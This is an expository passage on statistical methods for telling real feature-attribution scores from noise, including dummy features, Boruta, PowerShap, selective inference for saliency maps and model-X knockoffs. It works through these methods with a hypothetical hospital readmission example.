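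With 999 dummies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and two measurements with that p-value are enough for the procedure to select them. If all 20 relevant measurements beat every dummy, the procedure selects them along with about two irrelevant ones. With 22 measurements selected, the condition is $p \le 0.011$, so a measurement can score lower than ten dummies and still be selected.

| | 19 dummies | 999 dummies |
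|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible p-value | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Irrelevant features with $p \le 0.05$, on average | 9 | 9 |
| Irrelevant features above the highest dummy, on average | 9 | 0.18 |
| Features that must beat every dummy before Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% selects any | 100 | 2 |

The second row stays the same because adding dummies makes p-values finer without changing what 0.05 means. But the maximum becomes a stricter threshold with every dummy added, so "higher than every random feature" is a weak claim with 19 dummies and a fairly strong one with 999.

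A user who expects about $s$ features to stand out can work out the number of dummies in advance. Benjamini-Hochberg can select those $s$ features only if

$$K + 1 \ge \frac{m}{\alpha s}.$$

For 20 features that means 99 dummies, provided all 20 beat every one of them. For a single feature it means 1,999.

Other methods can also set a threshold for the FDR. The knockoff method pairs each feature with its own dummy. TF-MoDISco, which searches attribution scores on DNA for recurring patterns, uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never changes direction.

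### One set of dummies for every feature

The number of false positives varies widely around its average of nine. All 200 measurements are compared with the same 19 dummies, so if these happen to score low, every irrelevant measurement is more likely to be a false positive. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) uses an old statistical name for this situation, "many-to-one comparisons to a control", and notes that the resulting p-values depend on each other.

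Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, worked out how much this matters. They look for outliers, such as fraudulent payments among normal ones. A program scores how unusual each new payment looks and compares that score with the scores of $n$ payments known to be normal, called the calibration set. The p-value is the share of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new payment's, with one added to the numerator and denominator. This is the hospital's formula, with normal payments replacing dummies and new payments replacing measurements.

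They prove that the p-values of any two normal payments have a correlation of exactly $1/(n+2)$, and that applying the same function to both p-values leaves the correlation unchanged. For 19 dummies it is 1/21, or just under 5%. This correlation is small, but every pair of the 180 irrelevant measurements shares it, so the variance of the number that pass grows by a factor of $1 + 179/21$, or about 9.5.

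If all 199 noise scores (180 from irrelevant measurements and 19 from dummies) are jointly exchangeable, the full distribution follows. The probability that no irrelevant measurement beats all the dummies is the probability that a dummy has the highest score, which is 19/199. The table compares this with a hypothetical hospital that draws 19 new dummies for each measurement.

| Irrelevant measurements above the highest of 19 dummies | Same dummies for all | Fresh dummies for each |
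|---|---|---|
| Average number | 9 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| Chance of none | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of 20 or more | 12% | under 0.1% |

So under the same rule, one hospital in eight would have at least 20 noise features on its list, and one in ten would have none.

Whether the dependence invalidates a procedure depends on how it uses the p-values. Fisher's combination test adds up their logarithms to test whether there is any signal at all. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test points as calibration points, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%, and that this rate approaches 50% as the imbalance grows. The imbalance is larger for a hospital with 200 measurements and 19 dummies, which has more than ten times as many tests as null scores.

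Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the FDR even though the p-values depend on each other. If one is small because the dummies scored low, the others tend to be small too. Statisticians already knew that the procedure works under this kind of positive dependence, and Bates and colleagues prove that p-values with a shared calibration set have it. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the same result. The FDR is at most $\alpha$ times the share of irrelevant features, which for the hospital is $10\% \times 180/200 = 9\%$. FDR control also holds for a refinement that estimates this share from the data and uses the gap between the bound and $\alpha$ to select more features.

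The proof assumes that the normal payments are independent of each other and of the calibration set. That is plausible for payments, but the hospital's scores all come from one network, where giving one column more weight leaves less for the columns correlated with it. The theorem therefore suggests that shared dummies alone will not invalidate Benjamini-Hochberg, but it does not guarantee the 9% for attribution scores.

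The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital could have drawn, and it has only one. For a given set, the true false positive rate at a nominal 5% follows a Beta distribution. With 19 dummies, that rate exceeds 10% for about one set in seven. With 999 dummies, it has a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration points, the adjustment they derive from Simes's inequality raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The hospital would then need ten measurements above every dummy, instead of two, before Benjamini-Hochberg selected any.

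### Stable scores can still be noise

People sometimes judge a score by how much it varies when they repeat the analysis. *RoSHAP* is a recent method of this kind. It draws a new sample of the same size from the training data, with replacement (a bootstrap sample), refits the model, computes Shapley values on the examples left out, and repeats this many times. Each feature $j$ then gets the score

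$$(1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which its total attribution is exactly zero, $m_j$ is the median of the non-zero totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. A feature ranks high if its contribution is frequent, large and steady.

Repeating the analysis on bootstrap samples improves the ranking. In a simulation with 600 examples and 1,000 features, ten of which carried signal, a single run of a tree-based model assigned no importance to the strongest signal feature. After 1,000 bootstrap runs, this feature ranked first, and eight of the ten were among the top 12. But the lowest of the ten ranked 85th, behind 75 noise features, and the score has no built-in cutoff between signal and noise.

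An interval from resampling can't supply such a value, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same patients. In the earlier example of a linear model with 1,000 patients and 100 irrelevant features, the largest accidental weight is near 0.09 and the standard error is about 0.03. Resampling would give that weight a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.15. The interval excludes zero because the correlation is present in these 1,000 patients, so most resamples will contain it. If the hospital looks at absolute scores, even a useless feature whose weight changes sign between resamples gets an interval above zero.

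A feature that matters can also look unstable. If two columns hold nearly the same kidney value, a tree-based model may use one in some runs and the other in the rest, so both look unstable although the kidney value matters. A stability interval shows whether a new sample would give a similar score, whereas a null threshold shows whether an irrelevant feature could have got that score. The stability interval is useful before ordering an expensive gene test. One can combine the two methods by computing null scores in every bootstrap run and checking how often the feature's score exceeds them.

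### Testing a region on the image that suggested it

The hospital lists its 200 measurements before it sees any score, but with images the region to test is usually chosen from the attribution map. The map highlights part of a brain scan, and the doctor then asks whether anything is there. The map may have highlighted those pixels because noise happened to brighten them, so a test on the same pixels is biased towards finding something, a problem statisticians call double dipping.

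The usual remedy is to choose the hypothesis on one data set and test it on another. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* that this is impossible for a saliency map, because the map explains one particular input and there is no second copy of that input with independent noise.

Selective inference instead changes the p-value. Suppose the brightness of a patch is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if there is nothing there, and the map highlights the patch only if its brightness exceeds 1. The observed brightness is 2. An ordinary one-sided test gives 0.023, the probability that noise reaches 2. But nobody would have tested the patch if its brightness had been below 1. Noise exceeds 1 with probability 0.159, so among the empty patches that anyone tests, the share at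 2 or above is

$$P(X \ge 2 \mid X > 1) = \frac{0.023}{0.159} \approx 0.14.$$

The finding is no longer significant. A brightness of 4 would still have a p-value of 0.0002, so strong signals can remain significant after the correction.

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied this idea to attribution maps from convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. They model a scan as an unknown true image plus normally distributed noise, and take a second scan from a healthy person for comparison. The region $\mathcal{M}$ consists of all pixels whose attribution score is at least a fixed threshold $\tau$. The null hypothesis is that the true brightness, averaged over $\mathcal{M}$, is the same in both scans. (A second version of the test requires every pixel in the region to be the same.)

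To compute the p-value, they consider only those scans for which the network would have highlighted exactly the same region. This is much harder than in the example with one patch, since the condition now runs through the whole network. They make it manageable by also holding fixed everything about the two scans except the difference $z$ in average brightness. The possible scans then lie on a line,

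$$X(z) = a + bz,$$

and the task is to find the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of all values of $z$ for which the highlighted region stays the same. The p-value is

$$p = P\big(|Z| \ge |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\big),$$

where $Z$ is normal with mean 0 and $z_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed difference.

Finding $\mathcal{Z}$ is possible because many convolutional networks are built from piecewise linear operations, such as taking the larger of a number and zero, and any chain of these operations is also piecewise linear. Each pixel's attribution score therefore consists of straight segments along the line $X(z)$. The program solves a linear equation on each segment in turn to find where the score crosses $\tau$.

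Miwa and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. At a nominal level of 5%, their selective test controlled the false positive rate and the ordinary test did not. A Bonferroni correction also controlled it, but has to allow for every region the network could have highlighted, and an image of $n$ pixels has $2^n$ of them. For 256 pixels, a difference would have to be nearly 19 standard deviations from zero to count as significant. Bonferroni found the fewest genuine signals and the selective test found the most. On a brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the selective one 0.78. On a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was 0.0002. These two scans only illustrate the method, and the evidence for its error rate comes from the simulations.

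The test establishes less than the phrase "significant attribution" suggests, because its null hypothesis concerns the brightness of the brain, not the network's output. An untrained network whose map happened to cover a tumour would also get a small p-value, and Nishino and colleagues stress that their version of the guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained. Conversely, if a tumour differs from healthy tissue only in texture, the network may rely heavily on the tumour even though the test of average brightness detects nothing. Miwa and colleagues contrast their work with that of Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), who tested whether the model's prediction changes when plausible substitutes replace a feature. That question is closer to what most users of attribution want to know.

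Later work from Ichiro Takeuchi's group extends the method to other networks. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, compare the pixels inside the highlighted region with those outside it, so they need no second scan. Because the attention mechanism in transformers is not piecewise linear, they search for $\mathcal{Z}$ on a grid, with finer steps where the region is about to change. Their selective test kept the false positive rate at the nominal level on pure noise and had much higher power than a Bonferroni correction.

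They also tried a permutation test, which is the closest thing in these studies to a null baseline. It shuffles the image's pixels 1,000 times, runs each shuffled image through the network, and counts how often the difference between inside and outside is larger than in the original. The test did not control false positives, probably because neighbouring pixels were correlated in some of the experiments. Shuffling destroys that correlation, so the shuffled images are not exchangeable with the original.

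Nishino and colleagues extended the method to graph networks, which process data as points joined by links, and applied it to brain-wave recordings. They compared points scoring above 0.7 with points scoring 0.3 or below. On simulated noise, the selective test's false positive rate again stayed at the 5% level, while the ordinary test's rate exceeded it.

All three studies assume normally distributed noise with a known or separately estimated spread. Shiraishi and colleagues checked five other noise distributions. The test was too conservative with one and produced slightly too many false positives with three. It failed with the fifth, a skewed distribution, even though the departures from normality were small. Computing time is another limit, because larger networks and inputs have more segments to search. Shiraishi and colleagues tested transformers with up to 12.7 million parameters and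 images up to 64 by 64 pixels, which were small by the standards of 2024. Software has made the tests easier to run, for example *si4onnx* (2025), a Python package for selective inference in deep learning models.

Selective inference also does not specify how to choose $\tau$, the score above which a pixel belongs to the region. The calculation treats $\tau$ as a constant, so the guarantee no longer holds if a user adjusts $\tau$ until the map looks convincing. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026), which tests the parts of a tissue sample that a network attends to, lets the user set the threshold directly or determine it from an independent data set. Null scores from other images would count as independent data.

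## Adding random features and retraining

The hospital can get null scores from dummy features in five steps:

1. Append dummy features, such as columns of random numbers, to the table of 200 measurements.
2. Train the network from scratch on the extended table.
3. Compute a global attribution score for every column.
4. Record a win for each measurement that scores higher than the dummies.
5. Repeat with new dummies and a new random seed, and discard the measurements that win too rarely.

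The network has to be trained with the random features, because training is when it fits weights to chance correlations. An already trained network has no weights for new columns, so their scores would be zero however noisy the other scores are.

### Random probes and shadow features

*Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) traces the idea to Stoppiglia, Dreyfus, Dubois and Oussar, who in 2003 compared real features with a "random probe". Their method selects features before the final model is trained. It picks the feature most correlated with the target, removes everything this feature explains from the target and from the remaining features, and picks again. At each step it computes the probability that a random probe would have ranked at least as high as the feature just picked. It stops when this probability exceeds the risk the user accepts.

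Kursa and Rudnicki's program, Boruta, compares real and shuffled features within the same trained random forest. In each round, it gives every feature a shadow feature, a copy whose values it shuffles across examples, and trains a forest on both sets. A feature's score is the average loss of accuracy when its values are shuffled, divided by the standard deviation of that loss across the forest's decision trees. A feature passes the round if it scores higher than every shadow feature.

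After several rounds, a binomial test compares the number of wins with even odds. For 15 or more wins in 20 rounds, the probability is

$$P(W \ge 15) = \frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{w=15}^{20}\binom{20}{w} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.02.$$

That would be enough for a single feature at the 5% level, but *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) describes Boruta with a Bonferroni correction in each round. With this correction and 200 measurements, a feature needs 18 wins in a one-sided test. Boruta confirms features that win significantly more often than chance, removes those that win significantly less often, and keeps testing the rest until it has decided on all of them or reaches a limit. In an example with 12 features and ozone as the target, the weakest confirmed features won about 92% of the rounds and the strongest rejected one won 12.5%.

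Boruta's null hypothesis is that a measurement has even odds of beating the best shadow in each round, which is far better than chance. An irrelevant measurement that is exchangeable with 200 shadows beats the best of them only once in 201 rounds on average. This null hypothesis would make Boruta extremely strict if the rounds were independent, but they all use the same patients. Boruta reshuffles the shadows every round, while the measurement keeps whatever accidental correlation with readmission it has in this sample, so an irrelevant measurement can win repeatedly.

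Suppose the scores of real measurements hardly vary between rounds. A measurement then beats the best shadow in more than half the rounds whenever its score exceeds the best shadow's median score. A noise score does so with probability $1 - 2^{-1/200}$, or about 0.0035. With 180 irrelevant measurements, the hospital should expect about 0.6 false positives, and running more rounds would not bring this number to zero. The number could be higher, because Boruta drops the shadows of rejected features, which makes the best remaining shadow easier to beat.

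Kursa and Rudnicki tested Boruta on Madelon, an artificial data set with 2,000 examples and 500 features. Five features are coordinates that determine the class, 15 are linear combinations of those five, and 480 are noise. Boruta confirmed all 20 informative features and none of the noise features. Noise features sometimes beat the best shadow feature in a single round, which is why Kursa and Rudnicki require repeated rounds.

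Boruta originally depended on random forests, but it now accepts any classifier that outputs importance scores, according to *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016). A popular variant, BorutaShap, uses Shapley values but works only with tree-based models.

### PowerShap

Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022), in *Powershap*, add a single random column instead of a shadow for every feature. One of their reasons is that doubling the inputs makes some models, such as neural networks, much slower to train. In each run, PowerShap draws a new column of random numbers between −1 and 1, trains the model on 80% of the examples, and computes global Shapley scores on the other 20%. After $I$ runs, PowerShap averages the random column's scores into one number $\bar b$ and gives feature $j$, with scores $a_j^{(1)}, \dots, a_j^{(I)}$, the p-value

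$$p_j = \frac{\#\{i : a_j^{(i)} < \bar b\}}{I}.$$

Verhaeghe and colleagues deliberately omit the added 1 of the empirical p-value from their formula, although they know this makes the p-values too small. At their default threshold of 0.01, and with no more than 100 runs, a feature passes only if it beats $\bar b$ in every run. The program starts with ten runs, estimates how many runs a t-test would need to reach 99% power for the features that pass, and adds runs accordingly.

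Requiring a measurement to beat $\bar b$ in every run is less strict than it sounds, because $\bar b$ is only the average null score and accidental weights persist in random 80% subsets of the patients, as they do in bootstrap samples. For example, if a linear model without a penalty on its weights is fitted to many more patients than measurements, and the accidental weights are normally distributed, more than one in ten irrelevant measurements beat $\bar b$ in all of the first ten runs. That is about 20 of the hospital's 180.

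*LLpowershap* (2024) describes the reverse comparison, which ranks the feature's average score among the random column's individual scores. This test becomes stricter with more runs, because the feature has to beat the highest null score rather than the average one. In the same linear model, fewer than 1% of irrelevant measurements would beat all the null scores from 100 runs, while nearly 4% would pass PowerShap's version.

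PowerShap did better than this in its published tests, which all used CatBoost, a tree-based model. On simulated data with 5,000 examples and up to 250 features, it found every informative feature and selected few noise features, as long as no more than half the features were informative. When 90% of 500 features were informative, it found only about 38% of those. On Madelon, PowerShap selected 22 features and BorutaShap selected ten. Only 20 are relevant, so PowerShap selected at least two noise features and BorutaShap missed at least ten relevant ones. The PowerShap code also supports deep learning models, but these tests don't show how well it works with them.

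### Choosing the dummies

A dummy should differ from the real feature only in having no link to the target. Gouveia, Silva and Amancio (*Auditing automated research assessment*, 2026) prefer shuffled copies to Gaussian noise because a shuffled copy keeps the original's range, variance, share of zeros and number of distinct values. They used Boruta with six classifiers, four of them ensembles, to check which official criteria for a Brazilian research grant distinguish the grant levels. Most criteria appear in several columns, one for each time window, so they shuffled related columns as a block. This keeps the correlations within a block and breaks those between blocks.

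The number of distinct values matters most for trees. A tree can split a column with 1,000 distinct values in 999 places but a yes/no column in only one, so a column of random numbers is much more likely to look useful by accident than a useless yes/no column. Boruta's shuffled copies, or shadows, solve only part of this problem. Boruta compares each feature with the best of all the shadows, so a yes/no feature still has to score higher than the shadows of continuous features. *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data* (2021) warns that Boruta inherits the random forest's problems with features that differ in scale or number of categories. *Feature Selection with Ensembles*, which also adds artificial features to tree models, changes how the trees are built to correct for columns with many values.

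Scale is a bigger concern for neural networks. If a column gives height in centimetres instead of metres, a weight a hundredth as large has the same effect, and a penalty on large weights will barely shrink it. The scale of PowerShap's random numbers, between −1 and 1, doesn't matter for trees, which use only the order of the values. For a network, the hospital should first rescale all columns, including dummies, to the same standard deviation. Even then, a normally distributed dummy is a poor match for a column recording a drug that only 1% of patients take, and a shuffled copy of that column is safer.

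The penalty also affects the comparison. A penalty that sets weights to exactly zero can give many dummies and weak features the same score of zero, so those weak features cannot outscore the dummies. A penalty that only shrinks weights avoids such ties but spreads credit among correlated features.

The number of dummies the hospital needs depends on the threshold calculation in the previous section. The hospital can add many dummies at once or collect null scores from one dummy over many training runs. The second option takes more training time but keeps the network closer to the one the hospital wants to explain.

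### How dummies change the network

After retraining, the attribution scores describe a network with extra inputs, not the one the hospital uses. In an ordinary linear regression with independent, normally distributed features, the variance of an accidental weight is proportional to $1/(n - p - 1)$, where $n$ is the number of patients and $p$ the number of columns. Going from 200 to 400 columns makes the typical accidental weight about 15% larger with 1,000 patients and 74% larger with 500. The real weights stay the same on average. The shadows therefore raise the noise level they are supposed to measure, and the hospital may discard weak measurements that exceeded the noise in the original model. Kursa and Rudnicki observed the reverse on Madelon, where removing noise features raised the scores of the relevant ones and separated them better from the rest.

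Adding random features can also change which of the original features a neural network relies on. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, trained networks on measurements from infected and uninfected lung cells. One branch of the network processed 4,896 proteins, another processed 138 metabolites (small molecules), and a final part combined the two. They added between 100 and 4,000 columns of normally distributed noise to the metabolite data, with means and variances drawn from those of the real metabolites, and trained ten networks at each noise level. The more noise columns they added, the less the Shapley ranking of the original features resembled the ranking without noise.

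Adjusting the layer sizes did not reliably keep the ranking stable. When the protein branch started with layers of 128 units, widening the metabolite branch and narrowing the protein branch as the noise grew made the ranking much more stable, but accuracy on new data fell. When the protein branch started with 512 units, the ranking was more stable if the layer sizes stayed fixed. The data set had only 60 samples, so these networks had far more inputs than examples even before Claborne and colleagues added noise. The hospital's network might therefore react less strongly to added noise.

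Dummies can also stop a network from learning at all. In 2024, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues hid two relevant features among random ones in data sets of 1,000 examples (*A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*). The class depended on whether the two features placed a point inside a ring. Once there were more than 32 features in total, every model they trained except the random forest predicted little better than chance. A network that can learn such a pattern from 20 inputs might therefore miss it when 20 shadows are added, and this would cause the relevant features to fail to beat the dummies.

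There is little evidence on how well Boruta itself works with neural networks. In *Noise-Augmented Boruta*, Gharoun, Yazdanjoe and colleagues (2023) replaced the forest with small networks, three of which had a single hidden layer of 5 or 16 neurons. They added noise to each shadow as well as shuffling it, and scored a feature by how much the F1 score fell when they disturbed its values. On four data sets, their version selected fewer features than the original Boruta, and networks trained on those features had F1 scores that were on average less than one percentage point higher.

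Gharoun and colleagues dropped the binomial test and kept every feature that won at least one of up to 100 rounds. If the rounds were independent, an irrelevant feature competing with 200 exchangeable shadows would have a 39% chance of winning at least once in 100 rounds. Their version still selected fewer features than Boruta, but they also changed the model, the shadows and the score, so the comparison can't show which change reduced the number.

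The selection also depended heavily on the strength of the disturbance. On recordings of brain activity with 178 features, disturbances scaled to 5, 20 and 50 standard deviations led to 31, 112 and 138 selected features, while the average F1 score stayed between 95.5% and 95.9%. We therefore can't use prediction quality to determine which of these lists is right, and none of the four data sets came with a list of the truly relevant features.

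### When a correlated copy beats its shadow

A noisy copy of a useful feature can outscore any random column, and shuffling the copy doesn't produce a better dummy. As a small linear example, suppose the target is exactly $y = x_1$ and $x_2$ is a noisy copy of $x_1$. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Then $x_2$ is conditionally null, because it adds no information about $y$ once $x_1$ is known.

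The hospital fits a linear model with a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the mean squared error. In neural networks, the same kind of penalty is known as weight decay. The best weights solve

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+\lambda & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1+\lambda \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the determinant of the matrix is $1.1^2 - 0.9^2 = 0.4$, so

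$$w_1 = \frac{1.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{0.4} = 0.725, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1.1 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 1}{0.4} = 0.225.$$

The model uses $x_2$ because two moderate weights have a smaller penalty than one large weight. The weights 1 and 0 predict perfectly but have a penalty of 0.1. The weights 0.725 and 0.225 have a squared error of about 0.015 and a penalty of about 0.058, for a lower total of about 0.073.

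A shuffled copy of $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $x_1$, $x_2$ and the target, so its expected weight is zero. In a sample of 1,000 patients, its weight would typically be about 0.0035 above or below zero. Global scores in a linear model are proportional to the absolute weights, so $x_2$ scores more than 60 times as high as a typical shadow and wins essentially every round. More patients would widen the gap, because only the shadow's weight shrinks towards zero.

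The problem exists at other penalties too:

| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Expected weight of the shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0 |

Removing the penalty solves the problem in this example, but networks usually have some regularisation even without a penalty. If training starts from weights of zero, the first step of gradient descent changes $w_2$ by 0.9 times as much as $w_1$, and stopping early leaves some of that weight in place. Penalising the absolute weights instead, by adding $0.1(|w_1| + |w_2|)$ to the squared error, gives weights of 0.95 and 0, so $x_2$ would no longer win.

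Whether the win is a mistake depends on what the hospital concludes from it.

| Conclusion about $x_2$ | Correct? | Kind of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses it | yes | functional |
| It is associated with the target | yes | marginal |
| It adds information to $x_1$ | no | conditional |
| The best linear model needs it | no | risk-based |
| Changing it would change the target | unknown | causal |

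Raskutti and colleagues include features with the same first four answers in their synthetic tests because such features distinguish methods that target different kinds of relevance. In this example, the model would even predict better without $x_2$. With only $x_1$ and the same ridge penalty, the weight is $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$ and the squared error falls from 0.015 to 0.008.

Kursa and Rudnicki would not call the result an error, because they designed Boruta to find all relevant features, including redundant ones, rather than the smallest set that predicts well. On Madelon they counted the 15 linear combinations as correct answers, although these add nothing to the five coordinates except perhaps a way to average out noise. A biologist who wants to find every gene related to a cancer would agree with them. Gouveia and colleagues also want to keep redundant features, because they are testing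 whether each official criterion carries any signal. Verhaeghe and colleagues consider redundant features informative too, but left them out of their simulation, so it can't show how PowerShap handles them.

The hospital would be wrong to pay for a second blood test just because $x_2$ beat its shadow. To find out whether the second test is worth the money, it could retrain the model without $x_2$ and check whether predictions get worse. *Feature Selection with Ensembles* treats relevance and redundancy separately, first using artificial features to remove irrelevant ones and then measuring how much the remaining features mask each other.

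Correlation also causes false positives among measurements that have nothing to do with readmission. Suppose two such measurements have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In a regression without a penalty, the accidental weight of each is typically $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.3$ times as large as that of a shuffled copy, so the measurements are not exchangeable with their shuffled copies. A ridge penalty of 0.1 reduces the ratio to about 1.3, but the same penalty gave $x_2$ its undeserved weight. The hospital can't fix both problems by tuning the penalty, because both arise from shuffling, which removes a measurement's correlations with the others. Knockoffs keep those correlations.

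## Knockoffs

In the ridge example, a fair comparison for the useless feature $x_2$ would be a dummy feature that also has a correlation of 0.9 with the useful feature $x_1$.

The statisticians Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced such dummies in 2015 and called them knockoffs. As the survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recounts, their method required a linear model and at least as many examples as features. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, removed both restrictions with what they call model-X knockoffs. These have to meet two conditions:

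1. If someone swaps any of the features with their knockoffs, the joint distribution of all the columns stays the same.
2. Once the real features are known, the knockoffs are independent of the target.

The hospital can meet the independence condition by generating the knockoffs without looking at who was readmitted. The swap condition is much harder to meet. It requires the knockoff $\tilde x_2$ to have the same relationship with both $x_1$ and its knockoff $\tilde x_1$ as $x_2$ has. Shadow features fail this condition because replacing $x_2$ with its shuffled copy would change that column's correlation with $x_1$ from 0.9 to 0.

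For normally distributed features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation matrix $\Sigma$, there is a formula. Given a patient's real values $x$, the knockoff values are a random draw from

$$\tilde{x} \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x - D\Sigma^{-1}x,\; 2D - D\Sigma^{-1}D\big),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $s_j$. Each feature then has a correlation of $1 - s_j$ with its own knockoff. A large $s_j$ is better, because a knockoff that is almost identical to the real feature is hard to beat. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the largest value that both can have is 0.2, which gives approximately

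$$\tilde{x}_1 = -0.05\,x_1 + 0.95\,x_2 + e, \qquad \tilde{x}_2 = 0.95\,x_1 - 0.05\,x_2 + e,$$

with the same random number $e$, of standard deviation 0.44, in both. The knockoff of $x_2$ therefore consists mostly of $x_1$.

Suppose again that the target is exactly $x_1$, and that we fit the linear model to all four columns with the same ridge penalty of 0.1.

| Feature | Weight of the feature | Weight of its knockoff | Difference in size |
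|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.577 | −0.090 | 0.486 |
| $x_2$ | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0 |

The penalty still gives $x_2$ an unwarranted weight, but it gives the knockoff of $x_2$ the same weight. In a real sample, the two weights would differ slightly by chance, and either could be larger.

### Why the sign is a fair coin

Let $Z_j$ be the global score of feature $j$ and $\tilde Z_j$ the score of its knockoff, both from a network trained on all the columns. The knockoff method uses the difference

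$$W_j = Z_j - \tilde{Z}_j.$$

Suppose measurement $j$ is conditionally null, meaning that it doesn't help predict readmission once the other measurements are known. By the swap condition, swapping its column with its knockoff before training leaves the distribution of the table of features and knockoffs unchanged. The table's relationship with readmission also stays the same, because readmission depends only on the other measurements, which the swap doesn't affect. The swapped data set was therefore exactly as likely to occur as the original. Training on the swapped data would give $-W_j$ instead of $W_j$, so a value of +3 is exactly as likely as −3.

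The argument also works for any group of conditionally null measurements at once, so their signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. It doesn't work for a relevant measurement, because readmission depends on the real column and not on the knockoff.

Each measurement's score is compared only with that of its own knockoff, so a yes/no column doesn't have to outscore the dummies of continuous columns, as it does in Boruta. Almost any score works, including an average of absolute Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, as long as swapping two columns also swaps their scores. The hospital would break this requirement if it tuned the network on the real columns alone and added the knockoffs afterwards.

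The argument doesn't depend on how readmission is related to the measurements, but it does require the hospital to know the joint distribution of the measurements. Candès and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of knowledge. They have good reason to avoid p-values that rely on a model of the target. In their simulations with 500 examples and 200 features, the standard logistic regression p-value for an irrelevant feature fell below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of cases.

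### From coin tosses to a threshold

If irrelevant features are equally likely to land on either side of zero, the negative values show how many of the positive ones are noise. For any threshold $t$, the number of irrelevant features with $W_j \ge t$ should be about the same as the number with $W_j \le -t$. The latter can't be larger than the total number of features at or below $-t$, which the hospital can count. This gives an estimate of the share of mistakes among the selected features, and the method takes the smallest $t$ at which the estimate is no higher than the target rate $q$:

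$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

Suppose ten features have the values 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, −3, 2, 1 and −1, and the target rate is 0.2.

| Threshold $t$ | At or below $-t$ | At or above $t$ | Estimated share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 2/6 ≈ 0.333 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |

The threshold is 4, and the method selects six features. At a target rate of 0.1, it selects none, because the estimate never falls below 1/6.

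With the added 1, the FDR is at most $q$ for any sample size and any relationship between features and target. Without it, the threshold in the example would be 2 and the method would select seven features. Candès and colleagues show that the version without the 1 controls only a modified FDR, whose denominator is the number of selected features plus $1/q$.

The added 1 also means that the method selects either no features or at least $1/q$, which is ten at a target of 10%. If only three of the hospital's measurements were relevant, the hospital would almost always get an empty list, however strong those three were.

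Knockoffs are random, so drawing them again for the same patients can give a different list. In the example, suppose a second draw turned the 7 into −7 and changed nothing else. The lowest estimate would then be 0.4, and the list would shrink from six features to none. The guarantee holds on average over many draws, not for any particular list, and it doesn't identify which of the six features are the likely mistakes.

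Candès and colleagues also describe a slower test, which gives each measurement its own p-value. It repeatedly replaces that measurement's column with fresh draws from its distribution given the other columns, retrains the model on each draw, and counts how often the new score is at least as high as the original. With 99 draws for each of 200 measurements, the hospital would train its network 19,800 more times, while the knockoff method trains it once. The slower test found more of the relevant features in their simulations, but like knockoffs, it requires knowing how the measurements are distributed.

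### Strong correlation and unknown distributions

The more correlated two features are, the more closely their knockoffs have to resemble them. When the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the largest common $s$ falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Suppose $x_1$ has a true weight of 0.3, the noise in the target has a standard deviation of 1, and the hospital has 1,000 patients. In the ridge model, $x_1$ then scores higher than its knockoff in about 99.9% of samples at a correlation of 0.9, but in only about 83% at 0.99.

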